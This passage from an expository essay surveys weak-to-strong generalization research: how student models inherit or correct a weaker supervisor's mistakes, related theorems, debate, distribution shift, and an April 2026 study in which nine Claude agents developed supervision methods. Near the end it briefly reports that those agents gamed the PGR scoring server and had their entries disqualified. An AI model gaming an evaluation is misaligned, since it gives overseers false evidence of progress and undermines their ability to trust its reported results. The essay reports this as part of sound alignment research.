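In a third version, the researchers added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student did not learn the random mistakes but copied the supervisor's predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

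Random mistakes average out, as in Yudkowsky's example, but predictable ones don't, because a student learns by treating similar questions alike. Suppose the correct answer to 100 similar questions is "yes", but the supervisor has labelled the 30 longest "no". The student can fit all 100 labels by learning to answer "no" when a question is long, and more data labelled the same way would only reinforce this wrong rule.

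Burns and colleagues also tried several error patterns on the language datasets, always with the same number of mistakes as a real weak supervisor. In some sets they flipped the labels of the longest or shortest questions, and in others the labels of the questions that the ceiling model was least sure about or most confidently got right. PGR varied widely across these patterns. Students trained on random mistakes often improved throughout training. Those trained on a real supervisor's mistakes often improved at first and then began to overfit, and students overfit much faster when the mistakes were on the longest questions.

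A supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this for students that learn in a simple linear way. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the supervisors' largest mistakes are of a kind it can't represent. This is a concern for superalignment because a more capable student can represent more kinds of mistake.

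### Supervisors that resemble their students

The mistakes of real models are neither random nor fully predictable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reflect accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions whatever they have in common. They used:

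similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

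Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the original language tasks with the confidence loss. The more a student resembled its supervisor before training, the less it gained, with a correlation of −0.85.

Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. They also measured gain relative to the student's accuracy before training, so a student that starts out badly has more room to gain. Similarity still seems to matter, but −0.35 is the better guide to how much. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation.

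Goel and colleagues then looked at questions the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The students answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they copied the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisors passed on some knowledge the ceiling model lacked. This is plausible, but two strong models trained on different labels will differ on borderline questions anyway, and the student will be right on some of those by luck.

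Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models from different developers, more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They compared models of roughly equal ability, so we can't infer from the trend whether people and superhuman models will make similar mistakes. The trend is more of a problem for bootstrapping, because models close in ability may make the same mistakes.

### What kind of mistakes do people make?

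Human errors are partly random. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that learned from games by players up to a certain skill level and then outplayed them. A model trained this way learns how likely people are to choose each move. If it always plays the most likely move, it is in effect taking a majority vote among the players. This removes blunders that only a few of them would make, but not mistakes that most players at that level make.

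*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied human labelling errors in a dataset where four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The errors were partly systematic. Some annotators made more than others, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, with the estimated error rate rising from roughly 6% to 35%. The same people were also inconsistent between rounds, which is closer to random noise. Sentence length and other surface features barely predicted the errors, so they were unlike the artificial errors that fell on the longest questions.

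The ambiguity figure needs some caution because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Some of the errors may also have been reasonable differences of interpretation, since annotators reviewing their own work were less likely to reject their labels for ambiguous items.

An error rate of 35% would not necessarily mislead a student, since most of the labels on ambiguous items still match the consensus. Labels become misleading when people are wrong more often than right on some recognizable kind of question. This study couldn't detect such mistakes because it took the consensus as the correct answer, even where everyone made the same mistake. These mistakes matter most for superalignment. If every reviewer overlooks the same sort of security hole, hiring more reviewers won't help, and a model that predicts their judgments well will learn to overlook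 it too.

Wen and colleagues also tried human labels on their blog-post task, where people do much worse than the model. Giving a base model the annotators' labels on 48 examples failed to bring out its full ability, but those labels were only 53.8% accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the model failed because it copied the annotators' way of judging or because labels this close to guessing contained almost no information.

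Burns and colleagues suggested a better test, in which third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. Children get many questions right but also make well-known systematic mistakes, such as thinking that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. A strong model could easily predict that mistake because its training data will have described it, so researchers could see whether training on the children's answers makes the model repeat it.

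## When does theory predict that a student will beat its teacher?

A student can outperform its supervisor even if it copies some of the supervisor's mistakes, and since 2024 researchers have proved several theorems about when this will happen. Most of the theorems concern models far simpler than GPT-4, often just a weighted sum of features that don't change during training. For such models, researchers can state exactly what conditions the student, the supervisor and the task must meet. We can then ask whether those conditions would also hold when people supervise a superhuman model.

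### Mistakes that the student can't fit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under two assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The theorem covers tasks where a model predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility. Error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct values, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

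The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of answers as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. Let t be the correct answers, w the supervisor's answers, and V all the sets of answers the student could learn to give. Training the student on the supervisor's answers means finding the point p in V closest to w.

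The first assumption, called realizability, is that V contains t, so the student could learn the task perfectly if it had the right labels. The second is that V is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in V also lies in V. V is convex if training adjusts only the network's last, linear layer, which is a common way to fine-tune.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Start at p and move a small fraction s of the way towards t. The new point, p + s(t − p), is still in V because V is convex.
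2. The squared distance from this new point to w is |p − w|² + 2s(p − w)·(t − p) + s²|t − p|², where the dot means the average product of the two differences over all questions.
3. No point in V is closer to w than p is, so the last two terms can't add up to less than zero. Dividing them by s and then letting s shrink to zero shows that (p − w)·(t − p) is at least zero. Geometrically, the lines from p to w and from p to t meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more.
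4. The supervisor's error is |t − w|² = |t − p|² + |p − w|² + 2(p − w)·(t − p). The last term is at least zero, so |t − p|² ≤ |t − w|² − |p − w|².

In words:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the trained student disagrees with the supervisor by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. If V consists of all linear functions of the student's features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error is exactly 0.12.

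If V also contains w, the student copies its supervisor perfectly, so the disagreement is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from the supervisor's mistakes that the student cannot fit, so it could be small for a superhuman model that predicts people very well.

People can measure the disagreement without correct answers, so they could in principle use it to estimate how far a superhuman model had surpassed them. But the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than they are, so they would first have to know that the model could represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their strong and weak networks, the disagreement measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the larger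 network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if V only comes close to containing the truth. If the student's best possible error with correct labels is 0.01 instead of zero, the steps of the paper's proof for this case raise the guaranteed maximum in the example from 0.12 to about 0.32, which is worse than the supervisor's 0.20. For a linear student, the geometry gives a lower maximum of about 0.18. On one dataset of molecules, the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was −0.89, although an error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

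Without convexity, the student can end up much worse than its supervisor. Suppose V contains only two points on a line, the truth at 0 and another point at 1.9, and the supervisor is at 1. The student picks 1.9 because it is closer to the supervisor, and its squared error is 1.9² = 3.61, compared with the supervisor's 1. This is an extreme case. Fine-tuning a whole network, as in the main 2023 experiments, doesn't generally give a convex set either, but it may behave much better. Charikar and colleagues simulated three non-convex students, and the gain still closely matched the disagreement.

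*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, which brings it closer to the 2023 tasks. But a student can lower its cross-entropy without getting more answers right, by becoming less confident in its mistakes.

### Noise in features the student doesn't use

A student may fail to fit its supervisor's mistakes because the two models rely on different features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand. The supervisor might use the overall design, which takes many features, while the student uses only the logo, which takes few. If the supervisor learned from a small set of noisy labels, it will have picked up some false associations between design details and brands. The resulting mistakes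 are almost random with respect to the logo, so they average out when the student learns from the supervisor's labels.

Their theory counts the features that each model needs for the task, which they call its intrinsic dimension. Let the supervisor use d_w features and the student d_s, with an overlap of k, and let N be the number of weak labels. If the features follow a normal distribution, the share of the supervisor's noise that the student inherits is:

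[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / d_w

With 200 features for the supervisor, 100 for the student and 1,000 weak labels, the student inherits 14.5% of the noise if the overlap is 10 and 50.5% if it is 90. Adding weak labels reduces only the noise from features that the two don't share, so with an overlap of 90 the student always inherits at least 45%. This could explain the correlation that Goel and colleagues found between similarity and smaller gains.

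The theory explains gains when most of the supervisor's error comes from noise in its training labels. Dong and colleagues found that students could fail to outperform their supervisors in simulations where this noise was low. For systematic error, such as a misconception that everyone shares, their general bound on the student's error is no lower than their bound on the supervisor's.

### Similar questions with better labels

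A student can beat its supervisor even when the supervisor's mistakes don't look random, if similar questions have correct labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies supervisors that make completely predictable mistakes and may leave some questions unlabelled.

In their experiment, the supervisor was a crude rule for judging film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The rule would wrongly label as negative a rave review that called the film's villain horrible. But a paraphrase of the same review might call the film incredible and get the right label. A student that learns the right answer for the paraphrase, and gives similar reviews the same answer, will also be right about the original.

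This correction needs two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning that it usually gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer. The data must also have expansion, meaning that the correctly labelled reviews have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues measure expansion with a number c. If c is 0.85 and a group of reviews makes up half of the correctly labelled ones, its neighbours must include more than 42% of the wrongly labelled ones. This has to hold only for sufficiently large groups that the student could get right.

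For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels reasonably well, their bound is:

student's error ≤ disagreement + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5c)

More disagreement between the student and the weak labels raises the limit on the student's error in the bound from Lang and colleagues, but lowers it in the theorem by Charikar and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the student has already found its best possible fit to the weak labels, so any remaining disagreement comes from the supervisor's errors. The bound also covers students that haven't found the best fit, whose disagreement may come from their own errors.

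The same conditions can explain how a student learns to answer questions that its supervisor can't label at all. If an unlabelled review has enough labelled neighbours, with right and wrong labels in about the usual proportions, a robust student can carry its answers over. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features and reported the worst of five runs:

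| True sentiment | Rule's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews the rule left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. A tighter version of the bound gave limits of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so the theory correctly distinguished the two cases. Expansion was about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. These figures are estimates because the group with the worst expansion is too hard to find exactly.

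The student's features also matter. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly. It would then correct none of the rule's mistakes and have to guess on the unlabelled reviews.

This theory is perhaps the most natural one for the million lines of code, since people could label the programs they understand and leave the rest to the student. But the theorem for unlabelled questions requires them to have direct neighbours among the labelled ones. A small program that people can check may not be similar enough to a huge one to be its neighbour. And if people overlook the same security hole in every variant of a program, that program has no correctly labelled neighbours.

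### Fitting every wrong label and still improving

A student can also outperform a supervisor that it is fully able to copy. Wu and Sahai (2024) proved this in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* for linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this overfitting benign when the classifier still does well on new questions.

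In this setup, the correct answer depends on one of the student's most prominent features. The supervisor also has this feature, but it stands out less. The supervisor is trained on a small number of correct labels, and its accuracy is barely above 50%. Its labels are therefore only slightly better than guesses, but the student gets a very large number of them. The student also has many more minor features than training examples, so it can fit the wrong labels by using tiny amounts of these features, which hardly affects its answers to new questions.

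The student's accuracy depends on λ, the ratio of signal to noise in its predictions:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

Accuracy is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 10. Wu and Sahai proved that, as the problem grows, a student approaches perfect accuracy if it has more than a threshold number of weak labels and ends up guessing if it has fewer. In their simulations, which started from only 50 correct labels, the improvement was gradual.

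This theorem supports the optimists more than any of the others. It shows that weak labels can be enough even when the supervisor is terrible and the student could imitate it perfectly. However, it assumes that the truth is already prominent in the student's features and that the supervisor's wrong rule is not. Wu and Sahai expect that a student would eventually imitate its supervisor if the wrong rule were moderately prominent and there were enough weak labels. The wrong rule might be that prominent in a superhuman model that has learned a great deal about how people think. They also expect imitation if the weak labels far outnumber the student's features.

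Different assumptions can lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Wu and Sahai, a 2024 analysis by Somerstep and colleagues found that naive fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

The theories so far give the student better or different features from its supervisor, which in practice usually come from pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more neurons.

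The gain comes from stopping training early. The correct answers and the supervisor's mistakes are both made up of many components, which the student learns at different rates. After training for time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−rt) of a component it learns at rate r. Suppose the rate is 1 for the correct pattern and 0.01 for the supervisor's mistakes. At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the pattern and 5% of the mistakes. At time 500, it has learned more than 99% of both, and with further training it approaches an exact copy of its supervisor.

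This resembles the 2023 results, in which students often improved at first and then lost accuracy. Early stopping helps only if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. In these networks they are, because a narrow supervisor's errors lie mostly in complex patterns near the limit of what it can represent. People's errors, such as a preference for long answers, are often simpler than the truth, and early stopping would then make the student less accurate.

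### How large can the gain be?

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit. If always answering zero counts as an error of 1, the student's squared error can't be lower than three quarters of the square of its supervisor's:

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.000075 |

The limit allows very large gains when the supervisor is good but much smaller ones when it is poor. It also applies to students with pretrained features. Chains of students face a similar limit, so bootstrapping doesn't avoid it in this setting.

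The limit doesn't cover a student that starts from a pretrained predictor and so can answer some questions before it sees any weak labels. GPT-4 is arguably such a student, since it could do many of the 2023 tasks from an instruction alone. The limit also concerns squared error rather than accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with the near-perfect accuracy that Wu and Sahai proved. If the correct values are +1 and −1 and a student predicts +0.1 and −0.1, every prediction has the correct sign, so its accuracy is perfect, but its squared error is 0.81.

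In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that a student can reach this squared rate, up to a constant factor, if the task has a single level of complexity and training stops at the right time. Their result relies on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like normally distributed ones, though their simulations fit it closely. For similar models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* that training on weak labels can improve the scaling law for the student's error.

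Tasks with several levels of complexity are harder, because the best time to stop training for one part may be the wrong time for another. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of about 1 in 1,000 can produce a student with an error of about 1 in 100,000, but not 1 in 1,000,000.

They also found a more serious limit when part of the task is too complex for the supervisor to represent. In that case, the best student improves on the supervisor only by a constant factor, however large the problem becomes. They conclude that a student can reduce the supervisor's noise, but "it cannot recover what the teacher could not represent." This looks like bad news for superalignment, where the most important parts of a task may be the ones people can't understand.

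But the conclusion depends on the student's features. Suppose the correct answers have a simple part that accounts for 80% of their variation and a complex part that accounts for the other 20%. The supervisor learns the simple part perfectly and misses the complex one, for an error of 0.20. A student that learns the two parts separately will also have an error of 0.20 once fully trained. If pretraining has instead given the student a single feature that combines both parts in the right proportions, the closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 0.8 times the correct answers, for an error of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

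That is still above the floor of 0.03, but the student has recovered most of a part that its supervisor lacked entirely. It would make no mistakes on a yes-or-no test that used only the sign of each answer. This is roughly the elicitation that optimists hope for, and it depends on what the student learned in pretraining, which Yao and colleagues and Awano and Suzuki examined in their 2026 papers.

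### Applying the theorems to people

Even networks with random features can outperform their supervisors, so the effect doesn't require any special property of language models. That GPT-4 outperformed a much smaller supervisor is therefore not enough alone to be good evidence for the optimistic view that it had hidden knowledge of the answers. Critics also can't assume that the students must have seen similar answers in pretraining.

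It is unclear whether the theorems' conditions would hold for people supervising a superhuman model. Lang and colleagues estimated expansion from data, but they needed correct answers to tell which labels were wrong, and nobody would have those answers for the tasks that matter most.

The theorems also don't settle whether weak supervision will get better or worse as models improve. In the geometric picture, a more capable student has a larger V. A larger V is more likely to contain the truth, which helps, but it is also more likely to contain the supervisor's mistakes, which reduces the guaranteed gain. Which effect is stronger depends on how a very capable model represents human mistakes, and researchers can find that out only by experiment.

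## Do the results hold with other models, tasks and methods?

The basic effect appears with other models. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They used the language datasets from the 2023 paper and two more. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

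The researchers then tried to improve on naive fine-tuning, mostly without success. They had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, hoping the copy would pick up fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. They also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity and used them to make predictions directly, to relabel the data, or to find and drop the labels that looked most wrong. These classifiers did well on a few datasets and poorly on many others.

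The confidence loss came closest to working. It won on 16 of 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely, but tests that also count the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 for the mean effect and 0.079 for the median. It must therefore have lost by more on the other five datasets than it won by on most of the 16. A developer using the method on one new task would probably see a small improvement but could see a larger drop.

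EleutherAI suggested that naive training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the ceiling model's remaining lead comes from what it learned from the correct labels, and no elicitation method could recover it. EleutherAI added that larger models might behave differently, as they did with the confidence loss in 2023.

### Adding debate

Jan Leike had proposed combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried one way of doing so, in which a strong model's arguments help the weak supervisor judge each question:

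1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for opposite answers to a question over three turns.
2. The researchers add the transcript to the question and fine-tune the weak model, Qwen-7B, on correct labels. They do this four times, with a different set of debates each time.
3. The four weak models label new questions with the help of debate transcripts, and the researchers average their predictions.
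4. They fine-tune Qwen-14B on the averaged labels.

| Task | Supervisor | Naive student | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
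| Human preferences between chat responses | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

The PGR figures look much better than the accuracies because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only two to four points. Debate added about one point or less to the naive student's accuracy. On human preferences, even the ceiling model did no better than guessing, so a PGR of 70% there is almost meaningless.

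Much of the gain also came from averaging several weak models. A single weak model that read debates gave a PGR of 50% on the science questions, not far above the 44% from naive training. Four weak models that all read the same debates reached 53%, and four that read different debates reached 76.5%. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, because the strong models began to follow the long transcripts and their instructions less reliably.

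Lang, Huang and Li measured PGR against a supervisor that had not read any debates, so some of the improvement may come from better labels rather than better generalization. That would be fine for developers, who only care about the final model, but it makes the experiment less informative about how far a student can surpass its supervisor.

Later work suggests that debate helps some judges more than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat their baselines on code and logic when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra turns of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. A third turn had not helped the normal judge. Both results make sense if a judge must be able to follow an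 argument to benefit from debate, but benefits most when it couldn't have solved the problem alone. People could probably follow arguments about some of the work that only a superhuman model could do, but perhaps not about the hardest parts.

A supervisor can also write critiques instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model's critiques improved a strong model's answers even when the critiques gave only general directions for revision. But misleading critiques could make the strong model perform worse than it did with no critique.

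### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar material

In the 2023 experiment, the supervisors labelled the same kinds of questions they had trained on. People supervising a superhuman model may have to judge work that is unlike anything they learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) by training supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another.

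They first trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and gave it corrupted ones to label. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. They then used the same pair of models as the 2023 image experiment, AlexNet and a DINO model, on wildlife photographs from new locations, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. On average, naive training recovered 1.8% of the performance gap, and training with the confidence loss recovered 2.8%. On ordinary photographs with no such shift, naive training recovered about 61%.

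Not all of that drop comes from the shift, because the datasets also differ in other ways. The results for text were less severe. When supervisors labelled product reviews by people whose reviews they had not trained on, a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters had a PGR of 30%, compared with 53% for familiar reviewers. Still, the image results show that a student with plenty of ability to recover can recover almost none of it when its supervisor labels images unlike those the supervisor trained on.

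Jeon and colleagues proposed RAVEN, a method that uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on all the examples, while the training adjusts the weight of each supervisor's labels. RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three image tasks from 1.8% to 16% with three supervisors, and to 19% with more.

The method usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no correct answers to check the supervisors against. It chooses the weights by favoring labels that the student can match easily. That should work when the student's predictions are good, but if the student makes the same mistake as one of its supervisors, the method could favor that supervisor.

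### Shortcuts that stop working

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a narrower kind of shift. A supervisor may have learned to tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most cows in its training data stood in pastures and most camels in deserts. This shortcut fails on unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert. The outcome depends on how common these unusual cases are in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student.

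For linear models, Liu and colleagues proved that the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student can lose no matter how many labels it gets. In the simplest case, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the error from the shortcut is proportional to:

supervisor: (t − l)²

student: (u − l)²

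Here l is the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data, u is their share in the data it labels for the student, and t is their share in the test. Suppose half of the test cases are unusual (t = 0.5) but only 5% of the supervisor's training data was (l = 0.05). The supervisor's shortcut error is 0.45², or about 0.20. If 5% of the student's data is also unusual (u = 0.05), the student's shortcut error is zero. If half of it is (u = 0.5), the student's shortcut error is also about 0.20 and this advantage disappears.

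Giving the student more balanced data can therefore make it worse, although balance normally helps. The likely reason is that a balanced set contains many more of the pictures that the supervisor's shortcut gets wrong. Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When supervisors were trained on unbalanced data, their students gained most from equally unbalanced data, and the gain shrank as the data became more balanced.

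Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the weak labels less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and settings, without anyone having to identify the unusual cases.

Choosing the right data mixture in the first place would be much harder. Developers would have to know which shortcuts human raters use and how often each one fails, both in the examples the raters learned from and in the ones they label.

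### Learning from preferences and written answers

The 2023 team trained reward models on weak labels but never used them to train a model that writes text. Jeon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student to write responses, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions of which of two responses people would prefer. Their method, direct preference optimization, trains a model towards preferred responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then judged the text the models wrote.

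In one test, the supervisor had learned from preferences about helpfulness but had to judge which responses were less harmful. The supervisor's own responses won 59.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A student trained naively on its judgments won 61.4%, and a student trained on correct preferences won 67.0%, so naive training had a PGR of 22%. RAVEN raised the PGR to 59%. Without the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness, naive training had a similar PGR, 23%, although it also had less data.

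This extension is useful because it measures what the student writes after training. Naive training recovered only a small part of the gap, as it had in OpenAI's reward modeling. The test can't show what happens with mistakes that people would miss, since GPT-4o learned from human judgments.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), another study of preference data, looked at individual errors rather than average performance. It examined four training procedures, including RLHF, for cases where the strong model becomes confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. The variance of the strong model's confidence scores gave some early warning of these failures. If this result holds up, it could be useful because people can measure a model's confidence without knowing the correct answers.

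Training a strong model on a weak model's whole answers may be riskier than training it on labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions to grade-school math problems and found that it learned no mathematical reasoning from them. They got better results with label refinement, which shows the strong model some examples from the weak one, has it write its own answers, and trains it on those. Training on solutions from a capable model still worked better.

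Somerstep and colleagues offered a theory of why both methods fall short. They treat a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and assume that aligning it changes only how often each one is active. Training on the weak model's answers passes its errors on to the trained model. Refinement avoids much of this, but the weak examples don't fully identify the intended concept, so some wrong concepts remain in the mixture. Under their assumptions, more data of the same kind can't remove either error.

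They also described an idealized procedure that does reach the right answer. It separates the strong model's concepts, uses the weak data only to identify which ones people want, and then uses the strong model's own version of those. In a small test, they tried to teach GPT-4o mini a persona. Training on weak answers made the model less accurate, while refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. A simple version of the new procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

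This is close to what the optimists mean by elicitation, and it supports them insofar as the weak data only had to bring out something the strong model could already do. But personas are easy to separate, and Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also already been trained as an assistant and was no longer a base model, so its failure on the math problems does not directly test the 2023 setup.

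Some results on mathematics are good. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested three families of models on two mathematical benchmarks. Filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student poorly prepared for hard ones. A two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions raised PGR substantially, to as much as 100% for some models.

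### Nine AI agents

By far the largest improvement came in April 2026 from the Anthropic study that gave the problem to AI agents. Wen and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model as the supervisor and the Qwen3 4B base model as the student. They chose small models so that each fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred, and the test included familiar data and data from other sources.

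Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers without outside labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and could run experiments, post findings to a shared forum and exchange code with the others. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

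The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. Without this, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic. Detailed instructions hurt performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than those that could run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

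The comparison with people is loose. The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own, and two people could not work 800 hours in seven days. But the agents' time was cheap, so they could try far more ideas for the same money.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could check their results an unlimited number of times and so were in effect using the test answers to choose methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this. The agents also found ways to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

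### How one of the methods works

The method that the researchers later tried on a larger model had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of question, then combines the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion:

1. Before any fine-tuning, the program asks the strong base model which of two responses, A or B, is better. It uses several differently worded prompts and presents the responses in both orders. For each version, it records how strongly the model favors A over B.
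2. It notes how confident the supervisor is, which response the base model prefers on average, how much this preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these facts to estimate two error rates for each pair of responses: how often the supervisor would choose B if A were really better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. It picks the rates that best explain the whole set of weak labels.
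4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the base model's opinion with the supervisor's label, which gives a new probability that A is better.
5. It fine-tunes the student on the new probabilities, estimates the supervisor's error rates again with the help of the student's improved predictions, and updates the labels. It goes through this twice.

Suppose the base model thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. For pairs like this, the program estimates that the supervisor chooses B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The odds that A is better are then:

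(0.8 × 0.3) : (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 : 0.12 = 2 : 1

The new label gives A a 67% chance of being better, even though the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were much more reliable, choosing B 10% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, the new label would give A only a 31% chance and would still favor B.

The confidence loss gives the student's predictions the same weight on every question, whereas this method relies on the supervisor where the supervisor seems reliable and on the strong model elsewhere.

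Its weakness is that it has no correct answers from which to learn the error rates. If both models prefer longer responses, for example, it will still count their agreement as evidence. With the numbers above, its estimate of the chance that A is better would rise from 80% to about 88% if the supervisor also chose A, whether or not A is better.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the supervisor even less in its later stages. It first trains the student on selected weak labels, then continues training it without labels to be confident and to give the same answer when the two responses swap places. A student that always preferred the longer response would meet both goals perfectly, so the method relies on the earlier training to steer the student toward the correct answers.

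### Did the methods transfer?

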